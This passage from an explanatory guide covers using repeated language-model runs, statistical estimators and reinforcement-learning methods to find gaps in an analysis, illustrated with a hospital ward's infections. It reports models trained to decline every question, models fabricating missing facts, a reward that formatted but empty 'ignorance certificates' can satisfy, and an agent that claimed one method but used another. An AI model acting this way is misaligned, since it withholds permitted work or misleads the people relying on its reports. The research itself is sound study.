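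Shuffling mixes real disagreements into both lists, so the baseline is the overlap to expect if both lists covered the same things. They evidently didn't, so this result doesn't mean that the models did worse than guessing. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was "Does free-throw performance become a decisive factor?", while one of the actual disagreements was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

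Cruxes from a single run came closer. The last two rows of this table exclude disagreements involving the chosen run, because its own cruxes could match those too easily.

| Cruxes compared with those from many runs | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: shuffled | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Named in advance, chosen run left out | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
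| From one run, chosen run left out | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

One run is still a poor substitute for many. In basketball, the dozen or so cruxes from one run covered only 28.6% of the disagreements in the sample.

In basketball, only 32% of the cruxes named in advance gave a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 91% of the actual disagreements. This vagueness does not seem to explain the low overlap between the two, because when the researchers asked for specific cruxes, 97% gave a value but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, though, because the baseline fell.

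The gap also appeared with three open models. A model predicted disagreements among its own runs only about a point better than disagreements among another model's runs, so predicting its own behaviour seems to give it little advantage. The size of the gap is less certain, because a second set of predictions changed it by about ten points on Metaculus. The matching model also missed about a third of the pairs that another language model labelled as the same, and nobody compared its matches with human judgements.

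### How many runs to compare

Two runs of a basketball forecast gave a median of four distinct cruxes, and nine runs gave 28. On average, five of the nine runs found 61% of those 28, and seven found 83%. These percentages overstate how complete the lists were, because the ninth run was still adding about as many new cruxes as the earlier ones.

On Metaculus, the number of distinct cruxes levelled off at about five within 12 runs. But some smaller sets of runs gave more than all 12 together, so part of the levelling off probably comes from how the program merges cruxes.

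Comparing all 36 pairs of nine runs cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game. Extracting cruxes from each run separately and pooling them took only nine calls and worked nearly as well, with an overlap of 28.2% against a baseline of 30.8%.

### What disagreements miss

A disagreement between runs may not matter. In basketball, some cruxes may have arisen only because one scouting report included a figure that another left out, and anyone could settle those by looking up the figure. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so their results don't show whether the cruxes that models failed to predict would have changed a forecast. They also didn't test whether seeing the cruxes helps people decide.

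A more serious problem is that an error shared by every run produces no disagreement. For example, every run would miss the three patients the meeting summary leaves out. Comparing runs can expose an assumption only if at least one run does not rely on it.

### Which crux to check first

The manager should start with the crux whose answer would change her beliefs the most. Its value of information is the amount by which she can expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty. For a conclusion with probability p, a standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy

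H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the conclusion is certain. If the answer to the crux is "yes" with probability q, and the conclusion then has probability p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no", the value of information is

VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 40% chance that extra testing explains most of the rise, and a 50% chance that the laboratory will confirm a change in testing. A "yes" would raise her 40% to 75% and a "no" would lower it to 5%. Asking the laboratory would therefore reduce her uncertainty by an average of 0.97 − 0.5 × 0.81 − 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.42 bits. A question about the staffing rota that could move her only to 42% or 38% would reduce her uncertainty by an average of about 0.001 bits.

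Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested whether models can name valuable cruxes about world events. They used 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of its probability. For each question, eight models read the same news articles and named one crux that should be settled within a given 30-day window. Another model then determined whether the crux was settled, and when. If the average price moved from p in the 24 hours before that moment to p′ in the 24 hours after, the crux scored

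p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Averaging this over many cruxes estimates their value of information, if the market's prices are sound and the cruxes caused the price movements. A crux that nobody could settle scored zero.

| | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | to 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to 57% |
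| The other five models | 0.009–0.012 | to 56% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | to 55% |
| The best moment, in hindsight | 0.129 | to 71% |

Only the first three models did clearly better than a random moment. The best moment in hindsight is an unfair standard because it includes surprises that nobody could have named in advance. The cruxes were still of some use, since giving other models the answers to Claude's cruxes improved the average Brier score of their forecasts from 0.198 to 0.176.

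Small differences in wording changed the scores a lot. One question was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved when the police made arrests, so Claude's crux scored 0.135. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002. The ward should likewise ask for the earliest fact that would settle a matter, such as the number of tests in March rather than the laboratory's annual review.

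### Good-Turing: how much of the next list will be new

Repeated runs can also indicate how many gaps no run has listed yet. Suppose the manager asks for a gap list in ten fresh runs and merges the rewordings. Counting each gap once per run, the lists contain 60 mentions of 24 distinct gaps:

| Number of runs that listed the gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
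| Number of gaps | 12 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 12 gaps that appeared in only one run are the most useful for estimating what is still unlisted. Each was nearly missed, so there are probably similar gaps that every run missed.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, makes this precise. Of the 60 mentions, 12 name a gap that no other run listed, so a mention picked at random has a 12/60, or 20%, chance of naming a gap that is missing from the other 59. The chance that a further mention would be new is therefore also about 20%. Each run mentions six gaps on average, so the eleventh run should add about 1.2 new ones.

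This estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the Good-Turing estimate from N independent draws is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the truth. For 60 mentions and 95% confidence, this comes to 67 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. Getting it down to ten points would take about 2,600 mentions. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the manager should not treat 20% as exact.

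### Chao's estimate: how many gaps are unlisted

The 20% describes mentions, and unlisted gaps tend to be ones that few runs would mention. To estimate how many there are, the manager can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. With S distinct gaps from m runs, of which Q₁ appeared in exactly one run and Q₂ in exactly two, the estimated total is

N = S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

For the ward, this gives 24 + 0.9 × 144/12 = 34.8. About 11 gaps that this prompt could produce are still unlisted.

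The formula is exact on average if every run lists each of the N gaps with the same probability p. The expected numbers of gaps that appear in zero, one and two runs are then

- Q₀ = N(1 − p)^m
- Q₁ = Nmp(1 − p)^(m−1)
- Q₂ = N × (m(m − 1)/2) × p²(1 − p)^(m−2)

Dividing Q₁² by 2Q₂ cancels the p² and leaves Q₀ × m/(m − 1). Multiplying by (m − 1)/m gives Q₀, the number of unlisted gaps. In practice, some gaps are much easier to think of than others, which makes the estimate too low. The manager should therefore treat 35 as an approximate minimum.

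If no gap appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero. A common variant replaces Q₁²/(2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/(2(Q₂ + 1)). Without the factor of 0.9, it gives about 33 for the ward.

### Comparing two lists

With only two lists, the overlap gives an estimate of the total number of gaps. Suppose one list has 20 gaps, another has 15, and ten are on both. The second list found half of the gaps on the first. If it also found half of all the gaps, there are 30 in total. In general the estimate is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is now the number of shared items. The two lists contain 25 distinct gaps, so about five are missing from both. Chapman's correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives a total of 29.5.

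Ecologists call this capture-recapture because they use it to count animals by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects their inspections missed.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a gap neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Two similar models break this assumption because they find the same obvious gaps. Suppose there are 100 gaps, 20 obvious and 80 obscure, and each model has a 90% chance of listing each obvious gap and a 5% chance of listing each obscure one. Each list would contain about 22 gaps and the lists would share about 16, so the estimate would be about 30 instead of 100.

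The opposite error occurs if the second run sees the first list and avoids repeating it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports a search for citations, done once by label and once by name. An author who cites something by label doesn't need to name it as well, so only 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up by name, and this small overlap made the estimated total too high. The manager should therefore base these estimates on runs that don't see earlier answers, and use prompts that show earlier answers only to find more gaps.

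### Estimates for language models

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) developed KnowSum, the largest use of these methods on model outputs, to estimate how many theorems and diseases a model can name. They asked nine models, all now old, for 20 theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times. A program checked each name against reference sites and merged names that led to the same page. The researchers then used a smoothed version of the Good-Turing method to predict how many new theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions.

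GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals, including unlisted theorems, were 1,064 and 1,189. GPT-4o had the higher estimate because more of the theorems it named were rare.

To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they extended the data at most threefold, so they give little support to a hundredfold extension. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised the totals. Each estimate therefore applies only to what the model can list with a particular prompt and settings, not to everything it has learned.

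*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects, using Chao's estimator to estimate how many useful short instructions remained undiscovered for a given task. For one question-answering benchmark, the estimate was 337 when a small model proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a leading model did. With one batch of proposals left out at a time, the first estimate ranged from 159 to 498.

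The totals also depended on how similar instructions were merged. With strict matching, nearly every instruction counted as new, so the total appeared to have no limit. With looser matching, the same data gave totals between about 191 and 550, depending on the benchmark.

Other researchers have used these methods to measure a model's uncertainty. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a prompt could have, including meanings that have not yet appeared. *SENECA* (2026) develops an estimate of the unseen share for very small samples, and its tests include samples of ten.

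Human reviewers leave out a lot as well. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied Chao's estimator to reviews from a 2021 machine learning conference. They estimated that one reviewer raised about 6% of the distinct issues that would eventually come up if more reviewers were added from the same pool. Some of these issues were not real, since the papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that a model could check against them.

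### What the 35 leaves out

All these methods estimate what the same sampling process would produce if it continued. For the ward, that process is one model, one prompt and six documents. If no run would ever mention a mislabelled tray of samples, the tray is not among the estimated 35.

Using several models can add limited variety because their answers often overlap. In CruxBench, different models' cruxes for the same question had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.75, where 1 is identical. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) also warns that repeated searches may share stored results, in which case 15 runs provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

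Unmerged rewordings push the estimates up. If four of the ward's 12 single mentions were rewordings of gaps that at least three runs had listed, merging them would leave 20 distinct gaps and eight single mentions, and Chao's estimate would fall from about 35 to 20 + 0.9 × 64/12, or about 25. False alarms also push the estimates up, because a model's odd mistakes often appear only once. The manager should remove false alarms before counting, as Li and colleagues did with invented theorems.

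A program should do the arithmetic. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent asked to estimate the number of useful documents in a collection by capture-recapture. The agent named the method in its work but got its estimate by scaling up a small sample.

### When to stop

A list can keep growing slowly long after new runs start to add little. In the repeated searches in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, ten runs found most of what 15 did, but rare items remained to be found. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) recommends sampling until the unseen share falls too slowly to justify another query. This approach works best with plenty of data. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) points out that a rule based only on the Good-Turing estimate can stop too early in small samples.

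The rule of three is simpler. If n runs produce nothing new, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of future runs would. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide how many conversations to collect. Someone who accepts a 2% chance that the next conversation contains something new can stop after 3/0.02 = 150 conversations with nothing new. The rule assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, so the confidence level is only approximate for someone who checks after every run.

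The manager might instead want to be sure that she has seen every common gap. The Good-Turing estimate isn't enough for this, because a 20% unseen share could consist of many rare gaps or one fairly common one. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on how common an unseen item can be. The simplest limit it discusses, for M possible items and n runs, is ln(M/α)/n at confidence 1 − α. With 35 possible gaps and 95% confidence, she would need 33 runs to rule out an unlisted gap that appears in at least 20% of runs. With 70 possible gaps, she would need 37, so an error in the assumed number of gaps makes little difference here.

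A workable rule for the ward, which nobody has tested on gap lists, is:

1. Do ten fresh runs with the same model, prompt and documents.
2. Merge rewordings, remove false alarms, and keep only the gaps that could change the conclusion. Otherwise trivial additions would keep the search going forever.
3. Divide the number of these gaps that appeared only once by the number of runs. This is roughly how many new ones the next run will add. If it is more than the manager is willing to miss, continue.
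4. Stop after 30 runs in a row without a new important gap. Fewer than about one run in ten would then add another.
5. Change the prompt, the model or the evidence, and start the count again.

The last step matters most if the first four have gone well, because a search that has stopped finding new gaps may still be missing a whole category of them. The manager could ask the laboratory manager to write a list of gaps without seeing the model's. If the laboratory manager lists five gaps and only two are also on the model's list, the model has found 40% of the gaps the laboratory manager thought of, no matter how many of its runs in a row found nothing new.

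## Training models to name gaps

Repeated runs can only reveal gaps that a model sometimes mentions, but training can change what it mentions. Researchers have tried rewarding models for noticing that a problem lacks a necessary fact, for giving several correct answers instead of one, and for writing a structured statement of what they don't know.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. On a maths problem, a correct final answer usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

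Under that rule, guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

The rule also works against second answers, even correct ones. Suppose an outbreak had two causes. A model names the first in 60% of its answers, the second in 10%, and a wrong cause in the other 30%. In the simplest mathematical model of training, each answer has a score s, and its probability is proportional to eˢ. One step of training changes the score by

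p × (r − r̄)

where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward, here 0.7. The first cause's score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the second's by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, while the wrong cause's score falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The new probabilities are about 67.5%, 9.7% and 22.8%. The second cause has become less likely, although it earned the full reward every time the model named it.

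### Rewarding a model for noticing a missing fact

A trainer can create a gap by removing necessary information from a solvable problem. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, made 120,000 such problems for a method called ACA-RL. A model first splits a solved problem into background, conditions and question, and draws a graph of how the conditions lead to the answer. It then makes one of those conditions incomplete, for example by deleting a number or making an exact relationship vague. The model rewrites the problem to read naturally, and a filter checks that the answer no longer follows. The filter was right on 93% of 556 problems labelled by experts.

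In one original problem, a contest has ten questions. A correct answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29, so she got seven right. The damaged version leaves out the 5 and the 2. A language model sorts each response into one of five categories, which determines the reward:

| Response to the damaged problem | Category | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "How many points is each answer worth?" | Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
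| "If a correct answer gains *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, she got (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*) right." | Answers conditionally | 0.6 |
| "The problem does not give enough information." | Declines | 0.3 |
| "Assuming 5 points for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, seven." | States an assumption | −0.3 |
| "Seven." | Makes up the missing fact | −1.0 |

To test the result, the researchers used 274 damaged problems that people had checked, and gave the five categories 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 points. These are the average scores for Qwen3-8B, with its accuracy on ordinary maths:

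| Training | Missing facts | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% | 37.1% |
| Rewards correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 64.6% |
| Also rewards "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 63.3% |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5% | 64.2% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model better at maths and much worse at handling missing facts. The same happened to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose score fell from 29.2 to 5.3, but Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3.3 to 6.2. The Qwen models had already trained on some of the researchers' synthetic problems before this stage, so their scores may have declined partly because they lost some of that earlier training.

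ACA-RL scored 51.7, only slightly above the 50 that a model would get by declining every time. The larger Qwen reached 57.2. Tong and colleagues report that refusals appeared early in training, and that questions and conditional answers replaced some of them more gradually. The training reward and the test also use the same categories, which favours ACA-RL over the model trained to say "I don't know".

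On ordinary problems, ACA-RL did modestly worse than training that rewarded only correct answers. It scored 2.4 points lower on school maths and 2.3 lower on a set of university science problems, and tied on LiveBench, a broader test. The size of the loss depended on the share of training problems that lacked a fact, which was about 30%. In shorter training runs, raising that share to 50% improved the missing-facts score from 43.8 to 53.2 but cut school maths from 90.1% to 82.1%.

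Some of the gaps are artificial. One original problem defines [n] as the sum of the factors of any positive integer n and asks for its value at n = 11. The damaged version gives the definition only for n below 10. The researchers treat a model that still applies it to 11 as having ignored a gap, though a person might reasonably apply it too.

### Supplying the fact when the model asks

ACA-RL stops after one response, so the model never uses the fact it asked for. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the conversation continue. If the model reported that information was missing, the program supplied it, and the model could receive more reward for solving the completed problem. The reward for noticing the gap halved with each turn the model took before reporting it, and the model was penalized for requesting information when the problem was already complete.

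Noticing the gap was only part of the difficulty, because the researchers had seen models write something like "we need to know" and then "let us assume". The table shows how often three small models reported the missing fact in school maths problems.

| Model | No help | Prompt warns of gaps | Trained to imitate examples | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 64.6% | 90.8% |
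| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.5% |

For the second and third models, a warning in the prompt produced most of the improvement that training did. Reward training helped more with the next step, solving the problems. The 3B model solved 73.5% of them after reward training, compared with 54.9% with the warning. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, 98% of its reports of missing information were correct.

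The model only had to write "insufficient information" to receive the missing fact, and Qiu and colleagues did not directly measure whether it asked for the right one. On a hospital ward, the model would have to name the laboratory report it needs before anyone could provide it.

### When a model learns to decline everything

Rewarding a model for declining to answer can train it to decline every time. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0.4 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 40%. But Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that standard training with such a reward could produce a model that always declined. In a maze where the program could walk to a safe square instead of the exit, it always chose the safe square when the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more, and ignored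 the square when the reward was 0.1.

The formula for a training step explains why the model gets stuck. Suppose it already declines 98% of the time, and is right in 1% of its answers and wrong in 1%. The average reward is 0.402, so the score for a correct answer rises by only 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. The researchers' remedy was to maximise

(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

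where c is the value of declining. The logarithm is steep when a probability is small, so a rare success gets a strong push. In the same example, the score for a correct answer now rises by about 0.59, a hundred times as much. The model still has to succeed occasionally, because training can't strengthen an answer that never appears.

One model was trained to follow instructions about caution, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On competition maths, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. Before declining to answer, the model sometimes wrote that it might need a theorem it could not recall. Such remarks resemble a list of missing information, but the training reward did not depend on their accuracy.

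### Rewarding several answers at once

To get several explanations from a model, a trainer can reward the whole list. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, call this Multi-Answer RL. The model writes K different answers, a₁ to a_K, and earns one point for each that belongs to the set of correct answers, Y*:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*]

Here 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A list with a repeated answer earns nothing. In a second version, the model also gives each answer a confidence qᵢ, and the reward becomes

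R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*] − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*])²

The subtracted term is a Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. The model therefore does best by reporting its true confidence.

The paper includes the model's answer for a 61-year-old man with chest pain and fever who was coughing up blood. The answer key lists nine possible diagnoses.

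| Model's diagnosis | Confidence | In the key? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.45 | No | 0.45² = 0.20 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | Yes | 0.65² = 0.42 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.20 | Yes | 0.80² = 0.64 |

Two diagnoses are correct and the average squared error is 0.42, so the reward is 2 − 0.42 = 1.58. The paper's "coverage" is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, which is 2/3 here. Recall is 2/9, because the model missed seven of the nine diagnoses in the key.

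The case comes from DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions with lists of plausible diagnoses. The table compares four ways of getting three diagnoses from Qwen3-8B, using the version of the reward that omits confidences.

| Method | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one answer, run three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Trained on one answer, then asked for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
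| Untrained, asked for three | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| Trained on three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |

Coverage rose from 0.62 to 0.79, while the accuracy of the first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. But accuracy fell by the same amount when the model trained to give one answer was asked for three, so the request for a list may have caused the drop rather than the new reward. Asking for three answers also accounts for some of the gain in coverage. In another evaluation in the same paper, on 5,000 cases, the trained model's coverage was only 0.68, which would give it almost no advantage over asking the single-answer model for three answers.

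The evidence that training on lists increases variety is clearer. When the researchers collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, the one trained on lists gave about eight different diagnoses and the one trained on single answers gave about four. In the 5,000-case evaluation, longer lists also contained more correct diagnoses, about 1.6 in lists of two and 3.1 in lists of five, although coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.62.

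In a second test, closer to the ward's problem, the researchers took questions that need two particular paragraphs to answer and removed one or both. The model trained on lists included the right answer among its three guesses for 27% of questions, compared with 23% for the single-answer model when asked for three guesses. Training rewarded lucky guesses but did not reward the model for pointing out that a paragraph was missing.

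The model also usually gave confidences that added up to 100%, which left no room for an answer not on its list. The training rules allowed a lower total, and the right answer was missing from more than 70% of its lists.

### Paying for variety

A model that can see its earlier answers is able to avoid repeating them, but it also needs a reason to. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, argue that the reward itself has to favour variety. Their method scores each answer on several points and rewards a list S for containing a good answer however those points are weighted:

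R(S) = the average, over random weightings w, of the best w · r(y) among the answers y in S

Suppose a grader scores explanations of the ward's infections on whether they explain the timing and whether they explain which patients fell ill. Explanation A scores 1 on timing and 0 on patients, and explanation B scores 0 on timing and 1 on patients. If the two criteria have equal weight, each explanation scores 0.5 overall, so a list of two versions of A earns as much as a list of A and B. If the weights are random, two versions of A still average 0.5, but A and B together average 0.75, because the list earns the higher of their two scores each time.

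The researchers compared this method with two that used fixed weights. They drew 30 answers from each trained model and recorded the score of the best one, using the fixed weights for all three:

| Task | Trained on one answer, fixed weights | Trained on three answers, fixed weights | Vector Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through a maze | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Reading questions with several steps | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
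| Identifying people and things from chained clues | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Training a model to write lists with a fixed reward was sometimes worse than training it on single answers. Variety doesn't explain all of these results. On the reading questions and the clues, the method with fixed weights produced more varied lists than Vector Policy Optimization, but its best answers were worse, so the answers in a list need to be good as well as different.

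On programming problems, ordinary training did better than the new method when the model had only one attempt. The new method also helps little when the scoring criteria mostly agree, since one answer can then be best under nearly every weighting.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues rewarded variety more simply in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (October 2026). A small model predicted the diagnoses at a hospital patient's next visit from earlier visits. It made 16 attempts, each naming one diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earned a reward of 1/n, where n is the number of attempts that named it.

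Suppose four attempts name pneumonia, pneumonia, pneumonia and bronchitis, and both diagnoses are correct. With an ordinary reward, all four attempts get 1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. With the divided reward, each pneumonia answer gets 1/3 and the bronchitis answer gets 1. The average is 0.5, so training makes bronchitis more likely and pneumonia less likely. The four rewards add up to 2, the number of different correct diagnoses.

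With the ordinary reward, the number of different correct diagnoses among the 16 attempts fell to 1.5 after 100 training steps. With the divided reward, it was 2.9. The researchers also measured recall, here the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that appeared in the model's top 30:

| Training | Recall |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5% |
| Ordinary reward | 34.7% |
| Divided reward | 40.3% |
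| Divided reward, plus direct training on the known diagnoses | 46.0% |

The divided reward mostly prevented damage, since the model trained with it scored less than a point above the starting model. Showing the model correct diagnoses directly produced the bigger gain. These included diagnoses that none of its attempts had named, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward alone gives no signal about those.

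### Rewarding a statement of ignorance

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-14B to write something much closer to a gap report. Each "certificate" states where the model's knowledge falls short, which concepts it needs, what to search for and how confident it is that it doesn't know. The 7,347 questions combined two subjects, such as biology and economics. The reward was

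R = 0.5 × overlap + 0.3 × min(1, concepts/3) + 0.2 × valid format

Overlap measures how many words the search query shares, in the same order, with a reference list of concepts. "Concepts" is the number of concepts the model listed. "Valid format" is 1 if a program can read the certificate; otherwise, the certificate scores zero.

Two of the three parts of the score don't depend on whether the certificate is right. Asked why the ward's infections rose, a model could list "medicine", "hospitals" and "statistics" in the correct format and earn 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 without identifying any gap. The third part can give a correct answer no credit. If the reference says "case ascertainment" and the model suggests searching for "how the ward detects infections", the overlap is zero, although the two mean much the same.

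The results fit these incentives. On 735 new questions, 99.5% of the certificates had a valid format, and the score for listing enough concepts was 0.97 out of 1. The average overlap was only 0.18, so it contributed about 0.09 to a typical reward of 0.59. In a direct comparison on 100 questions, training raised overlap with the reference from 0.0421 to 0.0436 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.0015 that Sahoo describes as a 3.6% improvement. Only 27 of the 100 answers improved.

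"Unknown unknowns" is also a doubtful description because Qwen3-14B, the model in training, wrote the questions itself. Every test question was supposed to be beyond the model, so the test would not have penalized a model that issued a certificate for every question it was asked, including ones it could answer.

### Rewards need a known answer

To reward a model for naming a gap, a trainer has to know what the gap is. ACA-RL's trainers knew which fact they had removed, the diagnosis studies had lists of correct diagnoses, and Sahoo had reference concepts. Arora and colleagues needed only the answer to each problem and no label for what the model lacked, but their model learned when to decline, not what to ask for.

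A model can even lose points for naming a real gap that the trainer doesn't know about. Suppose a trainer takes a folder like the ward's, removes the laboratory report, and gives 1 point for each real gap and −0.5 for each false alarm. A model that lists only the report earns 1. A model that also asks whether testing changed earns 0.5, because the trainer doesn't know about the new policy either and counts the question as a false alarm. Training would then discourage the more useful list, just as correct synonyms lose points when an answer key omits them. Puzzles such as HypoSpace's avoid this problem because a program can work out every valid answer, but no program can work out every gap in a hospital's evidence.

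Closed investigations might provide better answer keys. Zhang and colleagues took the correct diagnoses from each patient's next visit, which came after the records the model saw. A hospital could similarly give a model the documents that investigators had on the first day of an old outbreak, and reward it for naming the gaps that investigators later found to matter. Some of those gaps would have been unknown unknowns to everyone at the time. This suggestion is untested, and the answer keys would still omit whatever the investigators never discovered.

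### Do the skills transfer to new kinds of gap?

Models carry some of this training over to new subjects. Qiu and colleagues trained models on maths and tested them on general-knowledge and common-sense questions. The models noticed more gaps and solved more problems, and the smallest model's success rate on common-sense questions rose by more than 18 points. But the researchers had created the gaps in the same way as before, by removing a premise, so only the subjects were new. They acknowledge that their method covers a narrow set of missing information.

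Arora and colleagues tested their maths-trained model on a wider range of questions using AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable for various reasons, in subjects such as history and medicine. With the most cautious instruction, its F1 score for declining was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary chat model of the same size. With a less cautious instruction it scored 0.47, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. This is evidence that *declining* transfers to new kinds of question, but the score doesn't measure whether the model names what is missing.

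None of these experiments tested whether a model trained on damaged maths problems would notice an unread laboratory report, a selective complaints file or a cause that nobody had considered. If a company offers the hospital a model trained to recognise missing information, the manager should ask what kind of information the training problems lacked, and test the model on hospital documents with known gaps before relying on its lists.

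## Testing an analysis for completeness

Once the manager has a finished analysis, she can have a model attack it by looking for what it leaves out. The reviewer should be a fresh run that did not write the analysis, and it should have the same documents. No study has tested the following prompt:

> Here are a finished analysis and its source documents. For each conclusion, name the evidence that would most weaken it, and state whether the analysis used that evidence. Report a gap only if filling it could change a conclusion. For each gap, quote word for word the sentence it affects. If a conclusion has no such gap, write "none found". Then list every document you opened and how much of each you read.

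A reviewer that cannot answer "none found" will always report something missing. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025), which covers requests for changes to open-source software, uses a prompt that lets the model either list the missing information or return "No Defect Found". Even with that choice, models can report gaps in complete documents, so the manager should first test her reviewer on an analysis whose gaps she knows.

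### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose she takes the ward's final report on the infections and deletes five facts that its conclusions depend on, such as the number of patients tested each month. The reviewer reads the damaged report and names 12 gaps, including four of the five she planted. She checks the other eight and finds that three are real gaps she had not noticed and five are false alarms.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
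|---|---|---|
| Recall of planted gaps | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Precision, counting only planted gaps as real | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Precision after checking the other eight | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| False alarms, as a share of the list | 5 of 12 | 42% |

Without the check, she would have counted three useful discoveries as mistakes. But she can't use them to calculate recall for all real gaps. The reviewer found seven of the eight gaps she now knows about, which looks like 88% recall. However, three of those eight are known only because the reviewer found them, and there may be others that nobody has found.

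She should also measure the share of real gaps that would change what she does once she fills them. If two of the seven would change the cleaning plan, the share is 29%. She should calculate recall separately for these gaps too. Suppose two of the five planted gaps affect the plan, and the reviewer finds every planted gap except one of those two. Its recall is 80% overall but 50% for the gaps that affect the plan.

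One damaged report is too small a test. Finding four of five planted gaps is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so she should plant gaps in several reports.

### Planting an omission beside an intact copy

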